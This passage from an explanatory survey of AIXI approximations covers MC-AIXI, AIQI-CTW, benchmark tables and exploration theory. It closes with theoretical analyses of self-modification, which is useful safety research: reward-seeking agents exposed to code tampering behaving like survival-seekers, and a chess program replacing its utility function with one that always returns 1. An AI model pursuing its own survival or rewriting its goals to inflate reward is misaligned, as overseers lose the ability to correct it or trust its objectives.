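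Veness and colleagues made two changes to fit CTW to an agent. The bits of an action become part of the context for later predictions, but CTW does not predict them, because the agent chooses them. Each bit of the observation and reward also gets its own context tree, so Tiger uses nine trees. Without separate trees, CTW could treat a reward bit as an observation bit. The time to process a new cycle depends on $D$ and the number of bits, but not on how long the agent has been running.

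### Planning by simulation

ρUCT builds a tree of possible futures by simulating one future at a time. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Start at the present moment and follow the existing tree downwards. Pick each action by the rule given below, and draw each observation and reward at random from CTW's predictions.
2. On leaving the explored part of the tree, add one new node.
3. Continue with random actions until the planning horizon $m$.
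4. Add up the reward and use the total to update the average stored at every node on the path.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average. In step 1, the search must divide its effort between actions that look good and actions it has hardly tried. It picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

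$\hat V(ha)$ is the average total reward found so far after taking action $a$ in history $h$. Dividing it by the horizon times the range of rewards, $\beta-\alpha$, puts it on a common scale. $T$ counts visits, and $C$ sets how strongly the search favours actions it has tried less often. Suppose a node has had 100 visits, 90 to an action with a scaled average of 0.6 and 10 to an action with a scaled average of 0.5. With $C=1$, the scores are about 0.83 and 1.18, so the search tries the second action next. This exploration is simulated, so it doesn't reduce the agent's reward in the real environment.

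The context trees also learn during a simulation. ρUCT updates them with the imagined observations as if they were real, then reverses the updates when the simulation ends. Predictions late in a simulation therefore reflect what the agent would have learned earlier in it. This preserves the property of AIXI that made the agent in the lever example try the unknown lever, but only for information that leads to more reward within the horizon.

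With unlimited simulations, the averages converge to the exact expectimax values for the same model. With few simulations, the random actions in step 3 affect the result. In a preliminary experiment on one maze, Veness and colleagues replaced the random actions with actions predicted from the search's earlier choices, and performance improved significantly.

### Eight tasks with known optima

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine tasks. The best possible score is known for all except a version of Pacman. In most of the tasks, the agent can't observe the full state. In the smallest, a maze of four cells in a row, every observation is the same, so the agent can work out where it is only from its own moves and rewards.

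In Tiger, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for opening the door with the gold and loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger. It can also give up 1 point to listen, which indicates the correct door 85% of the time. Opening the indicated door after one listen loses 6.5 points on average, but opening it after two listens that agree gains about 6.7. In Extended Tiger, the agent starts in a chair and has to stand up before it can open a door, but it can only hear the tiger while sitting. The gold is worth 30 points.

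Each test had a learning phase and an evaluation phase. While learning, the agent often took random actions. At various points, Veness and colleagues stopped the random actions and measured the agent's average reward over 5,000 cycles. The table shows the resources the agent needed for near-optimal play and the average reward per cycle it earned with them.

| Task | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move | Search time per move | Average reward |
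| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

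In Tiger, an agent that listens until its observations favor one door by two, and then opens that door, should average about 1.08 per cycle. The measured score of 1.12 is within the range of chance variation over 5,000 cycles.

Kuhn poker is a two-player, three-card game in which bluffing matters. The opponent played an equilibrium strategy, against which the agent could average at most 1/18, or about 0.056, per round. The agent needed very little search but five million cycles of experience, probably because this advantage is tiny compared with the chips won and lost in each round and so takes a lot of data to detect.

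In tic-tac-toe, the agent played against an opponent that moved at random. Its main difficulty was learning not to lose immediately by playing on an occupied square, according to Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, a shorter paper on an earlier version of the agent.

### Comparison with rivals and with simpler planning

On these eight tasks, Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI with two other agents that learn from their whole history. U-Tree, which Andrew McCallum published in 1996, also sorts histories with a suffix tree, but it adds a branch only when a statistical test suggests it would help predict reward. Active-LZ makes predictions using the Lempel–Ziv data compression method, and it provably becomes optimal eventually if the environment depends only on a fixed number of recent cycles.

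MC-AIXI matched or beat both agents wherever they could be compared. Active-LZ learned much more slowly. In biased rock-paper-scissors, where the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random, the earlier version of MC-AIXI played optimally within a million cycles. According to Veness and colleagues, the published results for Active-LZ were still below the optimum after 100 million. Active-LZ also has to list every possible observation and reward in each cycle, which takes too long in tic-tac-toe because there are 19,683 possible observations.

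U-Tree did well on most tasks, but its statistical tests were so slow that it completed only 50,000 cycles in two days. The comparison with U-Tree is less certain than the other results because no reference code was available. Veness and colleagues wrote their own version and chose many of its settings, though they tuned it separately for each task.

They also tested how much the search tree contributed by comparing it with a simpler planner, which tried each first action many times, followed it with random actions, and picked the action with the highest average reward. Both planners used the same CTW model and number of simulations. On five of the eight tasks, their scores differed by 0.01 or less. In biased rock-paper-scissors, the simpler planner scored 0.20 and the tree search scored 0.25. In the cheese maze, they scored 1.25 and 1.28.

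The two planners differed greatly only on Extended Tiger, where the simpler planner scored −0.97 and ρUCT scored 3.97. An agent that only listened would earn about −1. Random play after the first move almost never produces the sequence of listening, standing up and opening the correct door, so the simpler planner had little chance of discovering it. Veness and colleagues conclude that an accurate model mattered more than multi-step planning in most of their tasks. The results are therefore stronger evidence for CTW than for ρUCT.

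### Pacman

The ninth task was a version of Pacman with about $10^{60}$ underlying states. The agent moved through a 17×17 maze with four ghosts and did not know the layout. Its 16-bit observation showed which neighbouring cells were walls, whether a ghost or food was in line of sight in each direction, whether food was close enough to smell, and whether a power pill was active. The agent lost 1 point for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught. It gained 10 points for each pellet and 100 for clearing the maze.

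The agent's average reward on this task rose with more experience and with more simulations per move. Nobody knows the best possible score, so the results don't show how close the agent came to it. Veness and colleagues watched it play and report that it had learned to avoid running into walls, look for food and flee from ghosts. It sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view.

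MC-AIXI had not learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, which Veness and colleagues count as a gap in its play. But they list no reward for catching a ghost, so chasing ghosts may not have increased its total reward much.

The settings explain some of this behaviour. Each cycle of Pacman takes 26 bits, so the agent's 96-bit context covered fewer than four cycles, and the agent planned only four moves ahead. With such a short memory and planning horizon, it had nothing to guide it in an empty corridor.

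### A test that draws its environments at random

Researchers chose the nine tasks by hand, most of them from earlier work. AIXI's claim to generality concerns all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned that claim into a test. They started from a definition of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed in 2007:

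$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}.$$

The score of an agent $\pi$ is the sum of its expected total rewards $V_\mu^\pi$ over every computable environment $\mu$ with bounded total reward, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. AIXI has the highest score, but nobody can compute the sum. Legg and Veness estimate it by generating programs one random bit at a time and letting the agent interact with each. A given program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler environments appear more often without any explicit weighting. The estimated score is the agent's average total reward over the sample.

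The environments were programs in BF, a language with eight one-character instructions, plus a ninth added to produce a random symbol. Almost any string of these instructions is a valid program. Because of the halting problem, any program that needed more than 1,000 steps in a cycle was discarded. About 90% stayed within the limit. Each program ran twice, once with its rewards reversed in sign, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

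Legg and Veness recommend comparing two versions of an agent by running both on the same sample of programs, so that neither benefits from easier environments.

Legg and Veness used a prototype of the test to score several artificial agents. The scores depend on the language, because it determines which environments are short. A language built around lists would favour agents that handle lists well. An agent as powerful as AIXI would score highly in any language if it could train on sample environments first, but for limited agents the language can change the scores.

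### What the smaller model class gives up

The score of an agent like MC-AIXI on such a test should depend heavily on how many of the sampled environments its context trees can represent. The convergence guarantee also requires that the trees can represent the environment. The bound on a mixture's prediction error includes a term for the initial weight of the best tree. For CTW, this term is $\Gamma_D(M)\ln 2$, which is only about 3.5 for the five-node tree with $D=3$.

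The other term, which measures the distance between that tree and the true environment, stays small if the environment has fixed rules and depends only on recent cycles that the trees can cover. Veness and colleagues prove that the total expected squared error then grows only with the logarithm of time, so the average error per cycle falls towards zero. They argue that the agent's actions approach the optimum if the agent can also recover from any mistake, which excludes environments like Hutter's heaven and hell. They admit that the argument about actions is not completely rigorous.

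Some simple environments have no good model among the trees. For example, an environment might reward the agent for repeating the symbol it saw 30 cycles earlier. A short program can describe this rule, so AIXI would learn it quickly. MC-AIXI would never learn it with four bits per cycle, as in the 4×4 grid, because 96 bits of history cover only 24 cycles. Pacman also has no exact model among the trees, because the last four observations do not determine where the agent is or which pellets it has eaten. The agent still played reasonably well because local cues were often sufficient.

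An environment inside the class can still be impractical to learn. Suppose the next bit is 1 exactly when the last 20 bits contain an odd number of ones. A program for this is a few lines long, but the suffix tree needs $2^{20}$ leaves, about a million, and has to learn each one separately because it cannot transfer what it learned in one context to a similar one. This probably also explains why the agent needed half a million cycles of tic-tac-toe, since a tree has to learn "do not play on an occupied square" case by case, even though a program can express it as a single rule. Veness and colleagues considered it unrealistic to expect this agent to handle real images or sound.

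The class also has no model of how the agent's actions might affect its own code, but AIXI's larger class shares that limitation.

### Replacing recent bits with logical features

Veness and colleagues suggested widening the class by letting the branches of a context tree depend on the answers to any yes-or-no questions about the whole history, not just on recent bits. The efficient averaging still works. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng built an agent on this idea in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022). Its questions are predicates in higher-order logic, a formal language that can express properties of complicated structures such as networks. A predicate for an epidemic might be "more than a tenth of this person's contacts have tested positive in the past week".

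The number of possible predicates is far too large to use them all, so the agent first selects those that help predict reward. It does this in four steps:

1. For each possible reward, mark the combinations of features and actions after which that reward is especially likely. A rare reward gets a lower threshold, because a selection method that ignored the imbalance would tend to drop the features that predict it.
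2. Take many random subsets of the predicates, and express the marking as a decision diagram, a compact chart of yes-or-no questions.
3. Simplify each diagram and see which predicates remain.
4. Keep the predicates that survive in a large enough share of the subsets that contained them.

The answers to the selected predicates form a short description of the current state. A modified CTW predicts the next state and reward from the previous state and action, and ρUCT plans with those predictions. Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested the agent on controlling epidemics in large contact networks, and report that the results support the method. They call the agent the richest direct approximation of AIXI known at the time.

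A predicate can refer to events from any point in the history, which removes the fixed limit on memory. But the agent can only use features it can construct from the logical language and background knowledge its designer supplies, whereas AIXI would have to discover them for itself. Twenty years after Hutter introduced AIXI, Yang-Zhao and colleagues still described finding a good practical approximation of it as an open problem.

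### AIQI-CTW: predicting the return directly

MC-AIXI spends most of its time simulating the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced AIQI, an agent that does no simulation. It predicts its return, the discounted sum of its rewards over the next $H$ cycles, directly from the history and a candidate action. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, but a small proportion of the time it acts randomly.

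The agent cannot calculate a return until $H$ cycles have passed. With $H=4$, the return from cycle 10 includes the rewards of cycles 10 to 13. AIQI therefore inserts the observed return into its history only once every $N$ cycles, where $N$ is at least $H$, so that each value is available before the next prediction. It keeps $N$ predictors with different starting points, so that one of them can predict a return in every cycle. It also rounds each return down to one of $M$ levels.

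Kim and Lee prove that, given suitable settings, AIQI eventually comes within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. AIXI does not have this property for small $\varepsilon$, because it never takes random actions. The proof assumes that AIQI's model class contains the true distribution of its returns. This is demanding because the returns depend on AIQI's behaviour, which depends on its predictions.

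AIQI also can't learn as much as AIXI from a record of another agent's behaviour, because it learns only how well that agent's choices turned out, not how well they could have turned out. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 if the agent chooses action 1 at every step, and a small reward if it starts with any other action. If the recorded agent usually started with action 1 and then made a mistake, AIQI learns to avoid action 1. AIXI would model the task itself and could find the best sequence.

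The version Kim and Lee ran, AIQI-CTW, uses context tree weighting for its predictors. They compared it with MC-AIXI on three of the original tasks, with eight random seeds for each experiment:

| Setting | Biased rock-paper-scissors | Kuhn poker | 4×4 grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon, both agents | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Context depth in bits, both agents | 32 | 42 | 96 |
| Return levels, AIQI-CTW | 9 | 9 | 13 |
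| Simulations per move, MC-AIXI | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| Total cycles, AIQI-CTW | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Total cycles, MC-AIXI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In rock-paper-scissors, MC-AIXI simulates up to 800 cycles for each move, while AIQI-CTW computes 27 probabilities, one for each combination of three actions and nine return levels. Kim and Lee plotted a moving average of reward against running time, and AIQI-CTW had the advantage on all three tasks. They do not give final values for the scores.

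The result is about speed and does not show that AIQI-CTW plays better in the end. To keep the running time manageable, Kim and Lee gave MC-AIXI far fewer cycles or simulations than it had needed for near-optimal play in 2010. It had 10,000 cycles instead of five million in Kuhn poker, and 40 simulations per move instead of 500 on the grid. They acknowledge that MC-AIXI can reach the optimum with orders of magnitude more computation. The two agents also had different settings for random actions in rock-paper-scissors. After 5,000 cycles, MC-AIXI was still choosing at random about 95% of the time, and AIQI-CTW about 61%.

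AIQI-CTW does not fully match the agent in the theorem either. The proof requires $N > H$, but the experiments use $N = H$. Context trees of limited depth may also be unable to represent the agent's own returns. AIQI-CTW avoids the computation needed for planning, but like MC-AIXI, it bases its predictions on a limited stretch of recent history.

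## Did the approximate agents explore as the theory says?

The approximate agents explored less than the theory seems to predict. MC-AIXI planned so few steps ahead that Veness and colleagues had to add random actions while it learned. In later experiments, AIXI-style agents without added random actions searched small mazes and then stopped, sometimes too early. Short planning horizons explain part of this shortfall, but the rest would remain even with unlimited computation, because AIXI itself can stop exploring too soon.

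### When an unknown action is worth trying

In theory, a Bayesian planner tries an unknown action when the information is worth more than it costs, counting only rewards within the planning horizon. Suppose lever A always pays 0.5 a step. The agent believes that lever B always pays 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise always pays nothing. Staying with A for $m$ steps earns $0.5m$. Trying B once, and going back to A if B pays nothing, earns on average

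$$0.1\,m+0.9\times0.5\,(m-1)=0.55\,m-0.45.$$

This is more than $0.5m$ only if $m$ is greater than 9. The first pull of B loses 0.4 on average, and each later step recovers 0.05. Trying B earns 54.55 over 100 steps, compared with 50 without trying it, but over four steps it earns 1.75, compared with 2.

More generally, with a horizon of $m$ steps, B is worth trying only if the probability that it is the good lever exceeds $1/(m+1)$. This threshold is one in three for a horizon of two steps and one in 13 for a horizon of 12.

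An agent with a short fixed horizon never tries B. Pulling A reveals nothing about B, so the agent faces the same calculation at every step. AIXI can avoid this particular problem by planning over its whole remaining lifetime. If it expects to live for 1,000 steps, trying B is worthwhile from the start.

### MC-AIXI's random actions

MC-AIXI could not plan over a whole lifetime, even by sampling. Veness and colleagues therefore used the longest fixed horizon that was practical to compute, between 2 and 12 cycles, and made the agent act at random some of the time. They reasoned that a little planning is often enough once an agent knows how its environment works. Random actions help it learn this and avoid settling on a strategy that looks best only because its beliefs are wrong.

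They describe the forced exploration as occasional, but the rates were high. The agent took a random action at cycle $t$ with probability $\varepsilon\gamma^t$, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.9 and 0.9999 and $\gamma$ slightly below 1. The last column of the table gives this probability after the amount of experience the agent needed for near-optimal play.

| Task | Planning horizon | Random actions at the start | Random actions by near-optimal play |
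| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-cell maze | 10 | 90% | about 0% |
| Cheese maze | 8 | 99.9% | 78% |
| Tiger | 5 | 99% | 8% |
| Extended Tiger | 4 | 99% | 60% |
| 4×4 grid | 12 | 90% | 7% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 99.99% | 61% |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 4 | 99.9% | 90% |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 99% | about 0% |

The random actions were turned off during scoring, so the scores measure how well the agent could use a model it had learned largely from random play. They are weak evidence that the agent would have gathered the same experience by planning alone. The planner chose over 98% of the actions in the four-cell maze and Kuhn poker, but only after a short initial period of random play.

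The rival agents also relied on random actions. Active-LZ acted randomly 95% of the time while learning, and lower rates made its results slightly worse.

### AIXI-style agents in a maze

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) tested planning more directly. Its agents chose actions with ρUCT, MC-AIXI's tree search, but had no schedule of random actions. Most experiments used one 10×10 maze. The agent started in the top left corner and could move in four directions or stand still. It could detect only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls.

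One tile held a dispenser that gave the agent 100 points with probability 0.75 in each cycle it spent there. The tile looked like any empty one, so the agent had to step on it to find the dispenser. The agent lost 1 point for each move and 10 for bumping into a wall. The best strategy was to walk to the dispenser and stay there, earning about 75 points per cycle. The agents planned six steps ahead with 600 simulations per move, and Aslanides and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs.

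In his thesis, *AIXIjs* (2017), John Aslanides gave the agents one of two models with more built-in knowledge than context tree weighting. He wanted agents that could solve a maze within a hundred or so cycles, and he explains that context tree weighting would have taken too long to learn the mazes.

With the first model, the agent knew the map and that there was exactly one dispenser, and it started by giving every possible location equal probability. With the second, it had to learn the map, and it treated each tile separately, so it could also represent several dispensers that gave rewards at different rates. After $n$ visits to an open tile without a reward, its estimated probability that a visit would give no reward was $(n+1)/(n+2)$. This was 0.8 after three visits and always stayed below 1, so the agent never completely ruled a tile out.

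With either model, the AIXI-style agent effectively stopped exploring after about 150 cycles. With the first model this was often sensible, because after one payout the agent knew where the dispenser was and had nothing else to learn. With the second, the agent sometimes left a dispenser to look for a better one. It explored significantly more of the maze and earned more on average than with the first model, though it began with less information. In a 20×20 maze, an agent with the second model explored widely but settled at a poor dispenser and missed a better one.

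The planning horizon was a serious limit. The agents planned only six steps ahead, but they discounted future rewards by just 1% per step, so those six steps carried only about 6% of the total weight given to future rewards.

This probably explains why the agent with the first model did worse when the dispenser always gave a reward than when it did so 75% of the time. If the dispenser is reliable, one visit without a reward rules a tile out. That should make the dispenser easier to find, but it quickly removed most of the nearby candidates, and Aslanides and colleagues say that planning over a few steps then became difficult. If every remaining candidate is more than six steps away, all the agent's plans look about equally bad. An exact planner would head for one of the distant tiles.

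The agents' starting beliefs also affected how they explored. Aslanides and colleagues compared the AIXI-style agent with one that always acts on the simplest hypothesis it has not yet ruled out. The second agent did much better in simple mazes with a reliable dispenser. It ranked hypotheses by simplicity, which put dispensers near the starting corner first. The AIXI-style agent gave equal weight to distant tiles and often went deep into the maze before checking the near ones. The second agent's advantage came from a prior that happened to suit the test, so the result is weak evidence about which agent explores better in general.

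### Why Thompson sampling did worse

Thompson sampling is an older method that also starts from Bayesian beliefs. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. Jan Leike, Tor Lattimore and colleagues proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that the method's average shortfall from the optimum approaches zero over time, a guarantee AIXI lacks.

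In the maze, it usually performed worse than the AIXI-style agent. Aslanides and colleagues give two reasons. Each hypothesis in their first model places the dispenser on a particular tile, so the agent walked to that tile and waited there for six steps. This made the search slow, because a working dispenser gives a reward three times out of four and a shorter wait would usually be enough to test the tile. And if the chosen tile was more than six steps away, the planner found no reward and the agent did nothing useful. The AIXI-style agent averaged over all the hypotheses, so it kept moving towards tiles it had not visited.

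The second reason is that the approximation breaks a condition of the proof, which requires the agent to follow each hypothesis long enough to cover nearly all the discounted reward. With the discount used here, covering 95% takes about 300 steps, but the agent in the experiments followed each one for only six. Thompson sampling also needs less computation because it plans with one environment at a time. When Aslanides and colleagues gave both agents a ten-step horizon and 100 milliseconds per action, the gap narrowed but did not close.

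The theorem concerns behaviour in the limit, so the result does not contradict it. The result shows that an agent with a better guarantee in the limit can perform worse over the few hundred cycles of an actual run.

### Agents that seek surprise

Another approach makes exploration the whole objective. Laurent Orseau and colleagues designed knowledge-seeking agents, which plan as AIXI does but replace the external reward with an internal reward for information. Aslanides and colleagues tested three versions.

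The Kullback–Leibler agent's reward is its information gain, the amount by which an observation reduces the uncertainty in its beliefs. The Shannon and Square agents are rewarded more for less probable observations. The Shannon agent's reward is $-\log\xi(x)$ and the Square agent's is $-\xi(x)$, where $\xi(x)$ is the probability the agent's model gave to what it then observed. In a world without randomness, an observation can only be surprising if the agent has something to learn, so all three agents seek knowledge. In a random world, an observation can be surprising even when the agent has nothing left to learn.

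Suppose a tile shows one of 1,024 symbols at random each time the agent looks, and the agent already knows this. The Shannon agent gets a reward of 10 bits for every look, while the Kullback–Leibler agent gets nothing because its beliefs do not change.

Aslanides put a noise source of this kind next to the agents' starting position. The Shannon and Square agents stayed with it and stopped exploring, while the Kullback–Leibler agent explored normally. The dispenser could unintentionally have a similar effect. Under the first model, once the agents knew where it was, its irregular rewards were the only unpredictable events left, so the Shannon and Square agents stayed there.

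In the standard maze, the Kullback–Leibler agent had visited 98.8% of the reachable tiles by cycle 200 with the second model (standard deviation 0.93 points across runs) and 77.2% with the first (standard deviation 20.6). The agent explores only what its model class treats as uncertain, and with the first model nothing was uncertain once it had found the dispenser. Every action then had the same value of zero, so the agent wandered at random.

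A more powerful computer would not make the Shannon and Square agents leave the noise, since staying there is optimal for the rewards their designers gave them. The Shannon agent also had an implementation problem, because its reward has no upper limit and ρUCT needs one to put values on a common scale. Aslanides set the limit at 1,000, which made ordinary rewards very small compared with the search's bonus for rarely tried actions. He thought this quite possibly caused some of the agent's poor behaviour.

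AIXI has no reward for surprise, so noise would not hold it in this way unless the noise also brought reward.

### What unlimited computation would not fix

The lever example also shows how an exact planner can stop exploring. If the agent has an infinite horizon and discounts rewards by 1% per step, trying B is worthwhile only if the probability that B is the good lever is above about 0.99%. An agent that starts with a lower probability will never try B, so if B is the good lever, the agent will forever earn half of what it could have earned.

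By the agent's own beliefs, not trying B is correct, since trying it would lower the agent's expected reward. It may still count as a failure under a different standard, such as the one in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), which requires success in every computable environment. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in each of these environments, the gap between its value and the best possible value goes to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over time goes to zero, so it may keep making mistakes as long as they become rarer.

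Hutter had conjectured that AIXI met the weak standard. Orseau proved in 2010 that it does not, and that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can meet it for all computable environments. His proof shows that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

Lattimore and Hutter showed that the strong standard is out of reach for any deterministic agent with a computable discount function. Their proof uses two worlds:

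1. In the first world, the action "up" always pays 0.5 and "down" pays 0. To be strongly optimal here, an agent must at some point stop choosing "down" for long stretches. With a discount of 1% per step, the relevant stretch is 29 steps.
2. The second world is the same, except that 29 consecutive "downs" after that point unlock a reward of 1 for every later "down".
3. The agent never makes 29 consecutive "downs" after that point, so the two worlds look identical to it. It earns at most 0.5, while a policy of always choosing "down" has a value of at least 0.75.

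The gap of at least 0.25 never closes. The argument requires a deterministic agent, because the second world is built around a point after which the agent is certain never to make the long detour. An agent that randomises at every step can reduce its chance of choosing "down" slowly enough to still complete infinitely many detours, while the expected loss at any moment goes to zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) later presented an agent that meets the strong standard.

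A second part of the theorem applies to agents that people can run. For any computable deterministic agent, there is a computable environment that simulates the agent and gives a reward of 1 only when the agent's action differs from the simulated one. The agent always gets 0 when 1 was available, so it fails even the weak standard. Formally, this includes a program that takes its "random" actions from a pseudorandom generator with a fixed seed. Such an environment is contrived, and the theorem does not establish how often an agent would encounter one.

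### Priors that prevent exploration

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found the more severe problem that the choice of universal Turing machine can completely determine an agent's behaviour. AIXI's prior depends on this machine because it defines program length, and different machines make different programs short. The choice matters little for prediction in the long run, since it changes the number of errors by at most a constant.

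Take any computable policy $\pi$, however poor, and let $\xi$ be an ordinary AIXI mixture. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 for ever after the first departure. Then combine them:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

The new mixture still includes every computable environment, so an agent that uses it is still an AIXI. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, about 99% of the weight is on $\nu$. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and the rest of the mixture make identical predictions, so no observation can shift weight between them. Departing from $\pi$ is worth at most about 0.0099 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent therefore follows $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than 0.01.

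Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In the lever example, an agent with such a prior could pull A forever because it believes that touching B would end all reward. In a task that rewards correct bit predictions, it could follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing. This belief has no effect if the agent plans only one step ahead, because it then ignores later rewards.

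Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind the dogmatic prior are unnatural, so one could object that nobody would choose it. But there is no accepted definition of a natural machine, and a machine that produces this prior can be close to an ordinary one. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a program for the original machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run on it.

They also showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because for any policy some environments reward its particular choices and punish the alternatives. Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal therefore doesn't distinguish it from any other policy.

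Despite these results, AIXI still learns to predict the consequences of the policy it follows, though not of the actions it avoids. Bayesian agents also become strongly optimal in fully observable environments where no mistake is permanent, provided that their effective horizon grows without limit. Leike and Hutter trace the general problem to discounting, which makes an agent start collecting reward before it has learned enough to overcome its initial bias.

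### Adding exploration back

The known remedies change the agent instead of giving it a faster computer. One is Thompson sampling. Another is BayesExp, which follows AIXI's policy until the expected information gain passes a threshold, then seeks information for a whole effective horizon. Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter proved in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) that optimism also works for certain restricted classes of environments.

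Kim and Lee give AIQI the simplest remedy, a fixed exploration rate $\tau$, so every available action has a probability of at least $\tau$ divided by the number of actions. They cite Lattimore and Hutter's theorem to show that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can guarantee a gap below 0.25 in every environment.

MC-AIXI's random actions resemble this remedy, but they become rare too quickly to provide a similar guarantee. Their probability shrinks by a constant factor each cycle, so the expected number of random actions is finite even if the agent runs for ever. That number is about 90 in the four-cell maze and about a million in tic-tac-toe.

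Permanent exploration can also be dangerous. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful. Suppose AIQI has five actions and $\tau=0.01$, and one action leads to a trap with no reward and no way out. AIQI will then take that action after 500 steps on average, even if it predicts the result correctly. Its optimality theorem still holds, because no policy could do better once the agent is in the trap.

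## Can an AIXI approximation modify itself?

MC-AIXI could not modify itself in any of its tests, because none of its available actions could change its program. No published experiment seems to have given an AIXI approximation access to its own code. The experiments therefore don't show whether these agents would modify themselves if they could. The evidence on that question comes from theory and from tests of other kinds of agent.

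### Why AIXI might misjudge damage to itself

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) calls the usual strict separation of agent and environment "dualistic". But a real agent is a program on a computer that is part of the world. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its own computer.

AIXI's equation makes the dualistic assumption in two ways. First, it selects every later action with a $\max$, so AIXI plans as if it will still be there, choosing well, whatever it does now. Second, AIXI's hypotheses about the world are computer programs, and AIXI is incomputable, so none of them can contain an exact copy of it.

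Suppose AIXI controls a robot, and a small reward lies behind the panel that protects the robot's processor. Forcing the panel open would wreck the processor. When AIXI evaluates this action, it adds the small reward to the best rewards it could collect afterwards, as if it would still be choosing the robot's actions. It may therefore force the panel open.

The reply is that AIXI can learn to avoid damage without understanding that the damage is to itself. Its model class includes programs in which forcing the panel open is followed by no reward, whatever the robot does next. If earlier knocks to the panel have led to lost reward, AIXI gives these programs more weight and will leave the panel alone.

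This works only if the agent survives its early mistakes. It can't learn from a fatal first knock, as in Hutter's example of heaven and hell. The damage must also change how the environment appears to respond. Suppose a fault makes the robot turn left when AIXI would have chosen right. If the fault is in the wheels, AIXI's history records "right" followed by a left turn, and AIXI can learn what makes its commands unreliable. If the fault is in the program that chooses actions, the history records "left" followed by a left turn. The environment has responded normally, so nothing in the history contradicts AIXI's assumption that it will choose the best action next time.

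AIXI also relies on a perfect record of its history. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, point out that a real agent's memory is part of the environment, which can alter it. They show that in some environments such an agent must behave randomly to be optimal.

The conclusions change when the agent's calculations include the risk to its code. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) analysed agents modelled on AIXI whose code the environment could read and overwrite. They concluded that, under reasonable conditions, the reward-seeking agent behaves like one whose only task is to survive. This result is theoretical and did not require running an agent.

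### Self-modification as a choice of policy

Everitt and colleagues treat self-modification as part of every action. At each step, the agent chooses both a move in the world and the policy that will choose its next action. If it keeps the same policy, it has not modified itself. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had used a similar model in 2011, in which the agent chose its next program. In a second version of Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent chooses its next utility function, the rule that scores how well events meet its goal.

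The model lets the agent make any modification at any time, at no cost. It also assumes that a modification has no direct effect on the environment or on the utility of what happens, so the agent has no built-in reason to seek or avoid one. The value of an action then has the usual form,

$$Q=\mathbb{E}\,[\,u+\gamma V\,],$$

where $u$ is the utility of the present step, $V$ is the value of everything after it, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The designer has to settle two points that do not arise for an agent that can't change. One is whether to score the future with the agent's present utility function or with the one it will have by then. The other is whether $V$ assumes that the present policy or the new one will choose the later actions.

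Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program whose text interface has a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose, using invented numbers, that good play scores an average of 0.6 per step under the original utility function. After the replacement, every outcome scores 1, so the program has no reason to play well, and its careless play scores 0.1 under the original function. With $\gamma=0.9$, all later steps together count nine times as much as the present one.

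| Way of valuing the future | Utility function used | Policy assumed for later moves | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | The one it will have | Present or new | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Present | New | 6 | 1.5 |

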